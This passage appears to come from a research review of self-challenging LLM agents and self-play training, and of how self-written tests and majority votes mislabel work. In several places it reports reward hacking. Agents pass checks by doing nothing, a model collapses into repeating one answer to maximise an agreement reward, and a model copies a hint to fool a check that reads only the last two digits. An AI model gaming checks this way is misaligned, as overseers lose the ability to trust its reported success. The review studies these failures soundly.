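Evidence from a later agent suggests the problem need not be common. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) describe ECHO, which stores written instructions for reaching a goal and keeps the shorter of two versions. They acknowledge that a very short early entry could block better ones, but say this is very rare because the model can decline to write instructions. They gave an agent 40 of these sets of instructions for picking up objects in a simple grid world, and it succeeded with 34. Only two of the six failures came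 from impossible steps in the instructions. Adding the keep-the-shorter rule to another agent slightly improved its results. However, the goals were simple and concrete, and a newer model, GPT-4o, wrote the instructions.

### Goals too vague to check

One of the goals LMA3 found for itself is "waste food." An agent that puts an apple in the bin has presumably wasted food. It is less clear whether an agent has wasted food if it roasts a potato and leaves it on the counter, or slices parsley that nobody eats before the episode ends. A person labeling these trajectories must first choose a meaning for the goal, and another person could reasonably choose a different one, so ChatGPT may not be wrong when it disagrees with a label.

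Another of LMA3's goals was to choose to put an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. The trajectory shows where the ingredient ended up, but the agent replays stored sequences and takes random actions, so it is unclear what would count as choosing the chair.

Goals can be vague partly because they are written in language. Teodorescu and colleagues favoured language because it leaves out irrelevant detail, so a goal such as reaching the garden can be met whatever the colour of the sky. But language also lets ChatGPT write a goal without specifying what would satisfy it. Colas and colleagues encouraged abstract goals by putting more imaginative examples in the relabeler's prompt, and the agent then found more varied goals. Nearly all of their 69 test goals, however, are simple actions on named objects, so a program can easily check whether they were achieved.

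The prompt for the check defines some terms. In one of its examples, "several" ingredients means at least two. Such rules make verdicts more consistent, but nobody can write one in advance for every phrase ChatGPT might invent, so "waste food" in practice means whatever ChatGPT accepts.

The keep-the-shortest rule then pushes that meaning toward less demanding interpretations. Suppose ChatGPT accepts two sequences for the same vague goal. In the first, the agent cooks a meal and throws it away. In the second, it takes an apple out of the fridge and leaves it on a chair. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, but the agent will keep the second sequence because it is shorter. Over many episodes, the agent will tend to settle on the least demanding interpretation that ChatGPT has accepted for a vague goal.

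One way to avoid this is to fix the goal's meaning before the attempt. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model writes each goal as code that calculates the reward. "Waste food" might become a program that looks for an ingredient in the bin. The program then scores every attempt by the same rule, although that rule may still be a poor definition of wasting food.

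## Self-Challenging Agents: writing the test together with the task

Two projects led by Yifei Zhou, about half a year apart, trained agents on self-set tasks but checked the results differently. In the first, a prompted model judged whether each finished attempt had worked. In the second, the model that invented a task also wrote a program to test the result, and some right and wrong answers to check the program.

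### Asking a model whether it worked

In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to use websites without any human-written practice tasks. A proposer model gets the name of a website, or a few screenshots, and generates a task that a visitor might want to do. The agent, a version of the open model LLaVA, has up to ten steps to complete it. An evaluator model then scores the attempt 0 or 1, based on the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer. The agent trains on the attempts that score 1.

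The method depends on judging a task being easier than doing it. An agent needs several correct steps to find a product and put it in a shopping cart, but an evaluator can check the result by looking at the cart. Zhou and colleagues tried the small open model Qwen2VL-7B as both proposer and evaluator. On 208 test tasks, Qwen2VL-7B itself succeeded only 7.5% of the time, but practice on tasks it proposed and judged raised the LLaVA agent's success rate from 18.0% to 23.1%. Programs scored the test tasks, so lenient judging by Qwen2VL-7B cannot explain the gain.

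In the main version, Claude 3 Sonnet was the evaluator. Its verdicts differed from people's on 8.6% of individual attempts, but its estimates of agents' overall success rates were off by only 1.7% on average, because false completions and false rejections partly cancel out. The 1.7% figure is the right one for comparing agents. The 8.6% figure applies to training, which uses the individual verdicts.

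In the PAE experiments, Claude 3 Sonnet also wrote a test function for each new task, after seeing three examples. Agents trained with these functions did worse than those trained with the screenshot judge, because the functions often required something that did not exist, such as a made-up web address. This made most tasks impossible to learn. A third kind of check used a model to score every step, but its scores were so lenient that the agent ended up worse than before training.

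### One retail task in four parts

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) goes back to test programs, but now the model explores the environment before it sets a task, and the harness tries out each test before using it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, writes the tasks as the challenger and attempts them as the executor.

One of the environments is a simulated online shop from Tau-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The challenger gets a customer's ID and about 15 tools for reading and changing the shop's records. It looks through the customer's orders, then writes a task in a four-part format called Code-as-Task. In one example, a customer named Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard.

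| Part | In the skateboard task | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The customer's name and email address, the order, and a request to return the skateboard through a PayPal account | Tells a simulated customer what to ask the executor for |
| Verification function | Looks up the order and checks the first returned item and the payment method | Gives the verdict after each attempt |
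| Example solution | Commands that make the required change in the database | Shows that the change is possible and that the test can accept it |
| Three failure cases | Near misses, for example with the wrong item or the wrong payment method | Show that the test can reject a wrong result |

The harness resets the database and runs the code. It keeps the task only if every program runs and the function accepts the example solution and rejects all the failure cases. Otherwise the challenger gets the error message and can revise its draft. The challenger might correct a mistake, but it could also weaken the test so that it accepts a faulty solution.

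During practice, the executor talks to the simulated customer and uses the shop's tools. The function then inspects the database, so an executor that announces a return without making one gets no reward. Checking the database avoids the problem Advani found with judges that read an agent's closing message. However, another instance of the same model wrote the function, so the check is still not external.

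The skateboard function also has a gap, although Zhou and colleagues present the task as a high-quality example. It checks the first item in the list of returns but not how many items are on the list, so an executor that returned both the skateboard and a helmet from the same order could pass. A failure case with an extra return would expose this, but only if the challenger wrote one.

### What the training achieved

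For each environment, Llama-3.1-8B generated 800 tasks and made 12,000 attempts at them. Training used only the attempts that the verification functions accepted. The researchers then evaluated the trained model on the benchmarks' own tasks and tests, so the results do not depend on any test that Llama wrote.

The researchers report Pass@1 and Pass@4. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, averaged over four trials. Pass@4 is the share it completes in at least one of the four. For comparison, they also trained Llama-3.1-8B with PAE, using the same model as proposer, agent and judge.

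| Environment | Original model, pass@1 / pass@4 | After PAE | After Self-Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 20.3 / 43.8 | 27.6 / 54.2 | 31.8 / 62.5 |
| Web Browsing | 16.2 / 42.1 | 14.0 / 38.2 | 44.9 / 67.6 |
| Retail | 8.9 / 15.7 | 9.8 / 18.3 | 13.0 / 25.2 |
| Airline | 2.5 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 10.0 |
| Average | 12.0 / 27.9 | 12.9 / 27.7 | 23.5 / 41.3 |

Self-Challenging raised average pass@1 from 12.0% to 23.5%, while PAE raised it only to 12.9%. More than 60% of the Self-Challenging gain comes from Web Browsing, where the agent has to find a fact on synthetic pages. The test there compares the executor's answer with an expected answer. Failure cases add little to such a test, since any wrong answer fails to match. In Retail and Airline, where the challenger has to write a program to inspect the database, pass@1 rose by only 4.1 and 1.7 percentage points.

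After PAE training, pass@4 in Airline fell from 10% to zero, but this drop involves very few successes. The researchers had removed 40% of the Airline tasks because an agent could pass them by doing nothing, and the published percentages are consistent with 30 remaining tasks. If so, the original model succeeded in three of 120 attempts, each on a different task, while the Self-Challenging model succeeded in five and the PAE-trained model in none. These numbers are too small to show that PAE did harm, and they give no sign that it helped.

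The comparison does not show how much of the overall difference is due to the check. PAE's proposer wrote tasks from only the tool descriptions and the opening page, so the tasks were often vague or impossible. PAE also had no filter, and its judge was a much weaker model than the Claude evaluator in the original experiments.

Another experiment separates these causes a little. The researchers had the larger Llama-3.1-70B attempt the tasks and trained the 8B model on all of those attempts, whatever the verdict. Self-Challenging's lead over PAE then shrank from 10.6 percentage points to 2.1. This fits the idea that better verdicts produced most of the original lead. But a model can learn from a stronger model's attempts even when the task is poor, so better tasks could also have mattered less here.

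Success on self-set tasks was a poor measure of progress. In Calculation, more attempts per task always raised the model's success on its own tasks, but when it had only 200 such tasks, the extra attempts slightly lowered its success on the benchmark's tasks. A sound test cannot prevent this, because a model can get better at a narrow set of tasks without getting better at anything else.

### How a filter can favour bad tests

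To see what each part of Code-as-Task contributes, Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write Retail tasks in four ways, from PAE's bare instructions to the full format. They collected 50 attempts for each version, and one author labelled them all by hand. An appendix lists 200 attempts per version, but 200 is more likely the total for all four, because the labelling took eight hours. That is 2.4 minutes per attempt if there were 200, but only 36 seconds if there were 800.

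| What the challenger writes | What the filter requires | Drafts kept | What the labels showed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only (PAE) | No code to test | – | Many impossible or ambiguous tasks |
| Instruction and function | The function runs | 47.7% | Only slightly better |
| The same, plus a solution | The function accepts the solution | 9.5% | Far fewer impossible tasks, but more false completions |
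| The same, plus failure cases | The function also rejects the failure cases | 5.2% | No false completions, but many flawed tasks |

A test function can run without errors and still be impossible to pass. In one draft, the function looked for an order that did not exist. Requiring a working solution removes such tasks, because no command can return a non-existent order.

The same requirement increased false completions through a selection effect. A draft can pass the filter because its function and solution are both correct, or because the function accepts almost anything. A small model often makes a mistake in one of the two programs, so many drafts with a strict function fail, while those with a function that accepts everything pass whatever the solution does.

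The published shares give an idea of how strong this effect can be. If they describe successive cuts of the same drafts, the solution requirement kept about one in five of the drafts whose function ran (9.5 out of 47.7). Suppose that 5% of those functions accept anything. They all survive, so their share of the remaining drafts is

0.05 / (0.095 / 0.477) ≈ 0.25

The proportion of functions that accept anything has risen from one in 20 to one in four, although the filter has made no individual function worse. The starting figure of one in 20 is invented for illustration, but Zhou and colleagues describe the same pattern. Overly lenient functions were a small share at first, and the filter increased that share.

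In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The function checks only that the order's status shows an item has been modified, so it passes both the correct exchange and an exchange for the wrong item. Other functions passed even when the agent did nothing.

Those do-nothing passes are especially dangerous in training. The executor learns from accepted attempts, and doing nothing succeeds on every task with this flaw, so a model could learn it as a general habit. A gap specific to one task, such as the unchecked helmet, is less likely to become a habit. Training can't push the challenger toward writing lenient tests, because its weights stay fixed. Proposer-solver training on reasoning problems often trains the proposer too, which can push it toward leniency.

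A function that accepts anything will also accept the deliberate mistake in a failure case, and the harness then discards the task. This last filter removed nearly half of the drafts that had survived the solution requirement. None of the labelled attempts at the remaining tasks was a false completion.

That result is encouraging, but 50 attempts are few. If false completions made up 6% of all attempts, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in 20. The precision of the check is even less certain, because it depends only on the accepted attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B rarely succeeds in Retail. If five of the 50 had passed and all five had really completed the task, the true precision could still be as low as 55%. The labeller could also see the function and its output, which may have influenced the labels.

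The failure cases also cover only the mistakes the challenger includes. If all three cases return the wrong item, a function that ignores the payment method will still pass. If one case has both the wrong item and the wrong payment method, the function may reject it for either reason, so the rejection does not show that both checks work. As with the agents Yin and colleagues tested, one misunderstanding can affect both the test and the trial answers.

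Filtering this heavily takes a lot of compute, because at a survival rate of 5.2% the challenger writes about 19 drafts for every task the harness keeps. Generating the Retail tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 24 hours for all the attempts at them. The filter also narrowed the range of difficulty, measured by the length of the example solution, for Llama-3.1-8B but not for Llama-3.1-70B, whose drafts passed more evenly across that range.

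### Nothing tests the instruction

Many tasks in the full format were still flawed, usually because the instruction left something out. One task is to return a smart thermostat, but the instruction gives no name, email address or other account information. The executor has to identify the customer before it can find the order, so it cannot complete the task. The verification function is still sensible. It checks the order's status, the item, the number of items and the payment method.

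The filter misses this because it runs the function against the solution and the failure cases but never checks the instruction. The challenger writes the solution after looking through the customer's account, so the solution can use an order number that the executor has no way to discover. A working solution therefore shows that the shop's tools can make the change, but not that the instruction contains enough information for the executor to know what change to make.

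The researchers themselves remove order numbers from the Retail instructions, so the executor has to identify the customer before looking up the order. This makes the task more realistic but could make some instructions ambiguous if the customer has several similar orders.

Zhou and colleagues count an attempt at such a task as a false negative. In most cases it is not a false rejection in the sense used here, because the agent could not do what the instruction asked. Since the model learns only from accepted attempts, an impossible task mostly wastes time, but an ambiguous one can do more damage. If the instruction is "Help me return one of my latest orders" and the function accepts only a particular order, an executor that picks one without asking will sometimes be right, and training will then reward the guess.

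Detecting missing information automatically remains an open problem. In Calculation, the researchers compared 800 self-set tasks with 800 that Llama had written from hand-made examples and detailed documentation, with some manual inspection. The model learned more from the second set, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity and missing information in the self-set tasks.

### Can newer agents write reliable tests?

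Llama-3.1-8B was a weak model even in 2025, so its low survival rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) measured how well newer agents write tests for benchmark tasks. The agent receives the task and the starting environment, but no reference solution and no attempts to inspect. It writes a verifier, which is then used to judge a set of prepared attempts. For a software repair, these are the correct patch, an empty patch, and the correct patch with one of its added lines removed.

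The researchers compare the verdicts with those of the benchmark's official test, after removing cases where they found the official test to be wrong. Simple percentage agreement would be misleading, because a verifier that rejects everything agrees 80% of the time if 80% of the attempts are wrong. They use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

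Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that two independent judges would reach if they accepted attempts at the same rates as the verifier and the official test. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A verifier that rejects everything gets 0. The researchers count a missing verdict as wrong, so an agent that delivers nothing gets a low score.

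When half of the attempts are correct, kappa equals t − f, where t is the share of real successes that the check accepts and f is the share of failures that it accepts. A check with t = 0.8 and f = 0 and another with t = 1 and f = 0.2 both have a kappa of 0.8, but if the agent succeeds only one time in ten, the first has a precision of 100% and the second 36%.

The researchers built Veritas by adding three things to an existing coding agent: a statement of what evidence the verifier will receive, a searchable library of rules for fields such as finance and airlines, and nine principles for writing tests. They compared it with seven ordinary coding agents, all running GLM-5.2.

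| Benchmark | Kind of task | Veritas | Best of the seven others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | Airline and banking customer service | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to open-source software | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing workflows | 0.548 | 0.474 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.465 | 0.387 |

The two lower scores may better indicate how Veritas would perform on new kinds of task, because Zhang and colleagues had developed it on tasks from the other two benchmarks. Harness design made a large difference even with the model fixed. On τ²-bench, the seven ordinary agents ranged from 0.16 to 0.73.

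Some agents scored badly because they often failed to produce a working verifier. On Terminal-Bench, an agent called pi delivered verifiers that agreed with the official test better than any other agent's. But 67 of the 189 attempts received no verdict, and pi's score dropped to 0.048.

When Veritas did deliver a verifier, the mistake was usually that the verifier was too strict. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. On τ²-bench, removing the writing principles lowered Veritas's score from 0.787 to 0.250, because the agent then added more requirements and its verifiers rejected more correct attempts. On one Terminal-Bench task, two other vendors' agents guessed the exact answer incorrectly and wrote verifiers that rejected the reference solution.

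This is the opposite of what happened to Llama's tests under the solution requirement, probably in part because the filters differ. Code-as-Task discards a test that rejects its example solution, which favours lenient tests until the failure cases remove them. Veritas has no example solution to run a test against. On the terminal benchmarks, the harness triggers one rewrite if a verifier crashes or accepts the untouched starting environment, but it cannot detect a verifier that rejects correct work.

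In training, strict tests would let fewer bad attempts into the examples than lenient ones. But a test that accepts only the expected form of an answer would teach the agent to avoid other valid solutions. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their verifiers to train an agent. Most of the attempts they judged were also constructed for the purpose, and real mistakes may be harder to recognise than an empty patch or a missing line.

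Official tests, by contrast, tended to be too lenient. The researchers examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench by making small changes to the reference solutions, such as leaving out a step. On 33 tasks, the official test rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted at least one of these altered solutions, and on average it rejected only 53% of them. On another 23 tasks, all in the airline domain, an agent that did nothing received full marks.

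## Self-play training: when the model's own verdict is the reward

When Voyager wrongly marks a task as complete, the error goes into a task list or skill library, where a person could find and delete it. In reinforcement learning, the verdict changes the model's weights, so a mistake can affect the model's behaviour on every later task. The verdict is the training algorithm's only information about the quality of the work, so training reinforces whatever passes the check, whether it is sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a trick that fools the check.

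In self-play training, the model practises on problems it invents. A proposer writes the problems, and a solver, usually a copy of the same model, attempts each one several times. A check determines which attempts succeeded, and the solver trains on the verdicts. In many systems the proposer trains too, and is rewarded for writing problems of a suitable difficulty. The updated models then start the next round.

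Difficulty matters because GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares a group of attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the solver learns nothing. Rewarding the proposer for mixed results avoids this and gives it no reward for tasks that the check always accepts. But it also keeps the solver's success rate down, which lowers the precision of the check.

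### Agreement among the model's own answers

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems without any human-written questions or answers. They made two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn.

To get a label for a new question, the solver answers it ten times, and its most frequent answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match this label, the proposer's reward is

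1 − 2·|p − ½|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers match the label, and zero when all of them do. After this training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those with between three and seven matching answers out of ten. The solver then trains on these questions, earning 1 for each new answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

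The value p measures how often the answers agree, not how often they are correct. Suppose the right answer is 15 but six of the ten answers are 12. The label is then 12, and training rewards the wrong answer. The six accepted answers are false completions, and any answer of 15 is a false rejection.

The proposer's reward has a similar weakness, because answers can split when a question is ambiguous as well as when it is hard. If a question has two equally natural readings, about half of the answers may follow each, and the proposer then earns close to the full reward. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to remove many ambiguous questions because agreement on them is often very low, but a question with two readings could easily pass.

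The researchers checked the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. The share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. The solver from the first round scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions.

GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so these figures are approximate. A second analysis, which used Google's Gemini as the reference, found lower accuracy and the same downward trend. It also included a version in which one model played both roles. All these experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that averaged 42.6% on human-written maths benchmarks before training.

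| Round | Correct labels, two models | Benchmark score | Correct labels, one shared model | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

The two-model version improved for three rounds, even though about half of the labels in the third were wrong, and then got worse. The shared model had worse labels throughout and peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence when a model answers its own questions.

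Falling label accuracy cannot fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse in its second round, when 53% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with only 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that models also lose variety, or amplify their own biases, when they train only on their own output.

The early gains also don't show that the labels were good. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as true ones. Rahman, Shen and colleagues then replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did about as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science even with 70% wrong, but Llama models deteriorated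 at 50%. A Qwen model may therefore learn useful habits from R-Zero's labels even when half of them are wrong.

### What happens when training on agreement continues

The wrong labels in that experiment stayed the same throughout training. When labels come from the model's current answers, the model can also earn more reward by changing the labels, because its answers only have to agree with each other more often.

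*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives a model towards whichever answer it was most likely to give at the start, right or wrong. This can help at first. Suppose a model practises on 100 questions. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its average accuracy starts at 41% and would rise to 70% if training made it always give the answer that was most common at the start.

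| | Before training | After full convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the 70 questions | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 30 questions | 20% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 41% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises by 29 points, but the model now gets the 30 questions wrong every time. It gives the same answer each time it attempts a given question, so it receives the full agreement reward on all 100.

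This calculation treats each question separately, but the model answers them all with the same weights, so it can learn one habit that produces agreement on every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They rewarded agreement among 32 answers to each problem. Humans wrote the problems, so a drifting proposer could not have caused the result.

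On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, the model at first improved as fast as one trained on the true answers. Its accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled, peaking after about 400 to 600 training steps. Then accuracy collapsed while the agreement reward jumped. The model had started writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the agreement reward because identical answers always match the majority.

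Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training near peak performance by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. Using fixed labels that the original model generated before training gave comparable performance and kept training stable. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also worked, even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other.

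That last remedy conflicts with R-Zero's proposer reward, which favours questions on which only about half of the answers agree. However, R-Zero computes its labels before each round of solver training and keeps them fixed during the round, which may be why its solver declined in the fourth round without collapsing. But four rounds are only 60 solver steps, and Shafayat and colleagues saw the decline begin after 400 to 600.

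The starting model also matters. When Rahman and colleagues used majority votes as rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths, made lasting gains. The more general Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Llama-3.2-3B could learn from majority votes after the researchers trained it on worked examples of reasoning, and it gained most if they had also trained it on more mathematical text.

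### Running the proposer's program

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid voting by choosing tasks whose answers a computer can calculate. Their model writes a short Python program and an input, and the harness runs the program to get the output. The three pieces make a triplet, and hiding one of them gives a task:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must produce | How the harness checks it |
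| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on that input and compares outputs |
| Induction | Some input-output pairs and a short description | A program | Runs it on the pairs, including some the solver has not seen |

Suppose the proposer tries to write a program that sorts a list, but the program drops the last item. In Code-as-Task, where the model writes a test for a task described in words, such a bug could make the test wrong. In a deduction task the bug does no harm, because the task is to predict what this program returns, and running it gives the answer. In an abduction task, any input that produces the required output counts, even if it isn't the one the proposer chose.

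The harness rejects programs that crash or use certain unsafe packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a program with random output has no single right answer. This catches most obvious cases, but a program that returns heads or tails at random would pass half the time.

Induction is less secure. The hidden pairs make it harder to pass by memorising examples, but a program can match every pair and still follow a different rule from the proposer's. The harness also doesn't constrain the description, so the description can be misleading.

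In Absolute Zero one model plays both roles, and the proposer's reward depends on r, the solver's average success rate on the task:

reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward. It pays nothing for tasks that the solver always or never solves, and most for tasks that it solves rarely. R-Zero's reward instead peaks in the middle:

| Share of attempts counted as right | R-Zero's reward, before the repetition penalty | Absolute Zero's reward |
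| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cannot occur | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row cannot occur in R-Zero because at least one answer always matches the majority label. In Absolute Zero, r measures success against the real output, so a low value means the task is hard for the solver.

But a task can be hard without being worth learning. For example, a program might scramble a number through thousands of multiplications and return the last digit. A solver that guesses will be right about one time in ten, so the proposer earns a reward of about 0.9. The interpreter's verdicts are all correct, but the solver earns its reward for lucky guesses. How often this happens would have to be measured, though the benchmark results suggest that most practice was useful.

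Zhao and colleagues started training with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model alternated between proposing and solving tasks at every step instead of in a few long rounds. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on human-written coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths benchmarks. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, from about 6 points with 3 billion parameters to 13 points with 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

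Training on reliable answers does not guarantee the largest gains. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero scored 49.9% on maths and Absolute Zero scored 46.4%. The gap is probably partly because R-Zero trains on maths problems and Absolute Zero on code. Absolute Zero did better on general reasoning with one of the four models tested, the smaller of the two based on Llama. How much a correct verdict helps also depends on whether the task trains the skills the benchmark measures.

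Absolute Zero used one model as both proposer and solver without comparable damage. In R-Zero, misconceptions shared by the proposer and solver can end up in the label. In Absolute Zero, the model's misconceptions can affect which program it writes, but not what Python returns when the program runs.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs tested, while a proof can cover every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs to check programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a formal specification, which states what inputs a function may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function and hints for a proof, and a tool called Verus tries to prove that the function meets the specification.

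Wilf and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B as a solver that makes ten attempts at each specification and learns only from those that Verus accepts. The specifications come from a proposer whose weights do not change. It is shown earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded, and told to write a new one at a given level. This gives only loose control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded in 55% of attempts on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

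Training began with 274 specifications translated from an existing collection. The researchers then tested the model on two other sets, MBPP and HumanEval, and compared it with a model that trained repeatedly on the original specifications without inventing new ones.

| Share of single attempts that succeed | MBPP | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier prompting method, no training | 6.5% | 7.2% |
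| Training on the original specifications | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Training on self-set specifications too | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same, but without checking solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

In the last row, the solver trained on every solution it wrote, whether or not Verus accepted it. Nearly all the benefit of the new specifications disappeared. On the original 274 specifications, success fell from 65.6% to 31.8%. This is much more direct evidence for the value of a check than Voyager's test without its critic, because removing the critic also removed its critiques.

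Success on the original set was also higher when the model spread 1,000 new specifications over five rounds (42.3%) than when it proposed them all in one (21.0%).

Verus is designed to be sound, so any program it accepts meets its specification for every permitted input, barring a fault in Verus or the software it depends on. It isn't complete, because no general checker for such programs can be both sound and complete. It rejects some correct programs because the solver has not supplied enough of the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore train only on accepted attempts and avoid methods that would penalise rejected ones.

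Soundness says nothing about whether the specification captures what anyone wanted. One of the paper's examples is a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification has two requirements:

1. Every number in the list is less than or equal to the result.
2. The result is one of the numbers in the list.

If the proposer leaves out the second requirement, a function that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number of its type, meets the specification. Given the list 3, 8, 5, it returns 2,147,483,647 instead of 8, yet Verus can prove that the function meets the specification. Similarly, every program satisfies a specification whose conditions on the input can never hold.

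The system filters out malformed specifications before they reach the solver, and fewer than half of the distinct specifications proposed were valid. But the filter uses a dummy function that Verus accepts without proof, so it can't detect whether a specification requires too little. The dummy contains a command that makes Verus assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. The guarantee therefore holds only if the harness keeps such commands out of the solver's programs.

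A weak specification probably does less damage in training than a wrong majority label. The solver learns a correct response to an easy request, which mostly wastes practice. It could still learn to look for trivial solutions first, but if the next specification includes both requirements, Verus will reject the constant. The proposer's weights never change, so no reward can push it towards weak specifications.

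### Training against a check with a fixed flaw

Most checks are tests that stay the same throughout training but accept some wrong answers, unlike proofs or majority votes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this case mathematically, assuming that the check never rejects a correct answer and that training follows the reward without random noise.

Let a be the share of answers that the check accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that precision is 1 − h. The share of all answers that are correct is then

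a·(1 − h)

Training increases a, but h can increase too. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 90% while precision falls from 80% to 40%. The share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%, although the reward has nearly doubled. In general, correctness falls whenever

a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

Whether h grows depends on how the different kinds of answer are related inside the model. Let G, H and N stand for correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. For each group, let v be the direction in which to change the weights to make that group more likely most quickly. Moya and colleagues prove that h grows when

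(v_H − v_G)·(v_G − v_N) + h·‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task tends to reduce these errors. The second term is never negative and increases with h. Errors that are already common among accepted answers therefore tend to become more common, because they contribute more to each update.

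Whether self-play training improves correctness can depend on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a small simulation, correctness and reward both rose when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot, in general, be detected from the training log. Two versions of a training run could have the same questions, answers and verdicts, even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so both versions produce the same log, and no program that uses only that log can tell them apart. Someone who works out an answer independently can, but that adds information the check did not supply.

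Logs can still be useful. The sudden jump in agreement that Shafayat and colleagues saw was a good warning sign, because a model is unlikely to master competition maths all at once. But recognising that sign takes outside knowledge about how models learn, and a gradual loss of precision might give no such warning. Huang and colleagues needed GPT-4o and Gemini to find out that R-Zero's labels were getting worse.

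To test the theory on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check read only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that started with wrong digits but ended with the correct two, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

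The researchers designed the task so that the check would be easy to game. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples in which 30% of the answers were correct and 30% were wrong but would pass the check. The experiment shows how far reward can diverge from correctness, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

It also shows that a little outside information can help a lot. In another version, an audit checked whether some accepted answers were correct. Training then moved the weights away from the errors the audit found, with an adjustment meant to avoid lowering the acceptance rate. Correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when only a quarter were. Auditing a sample works here because the errors are all of one kind, so finding some of them helps to suppress the rest. A model with many unrelated kinds of error would probably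 need more audits.

### Proposers that drift

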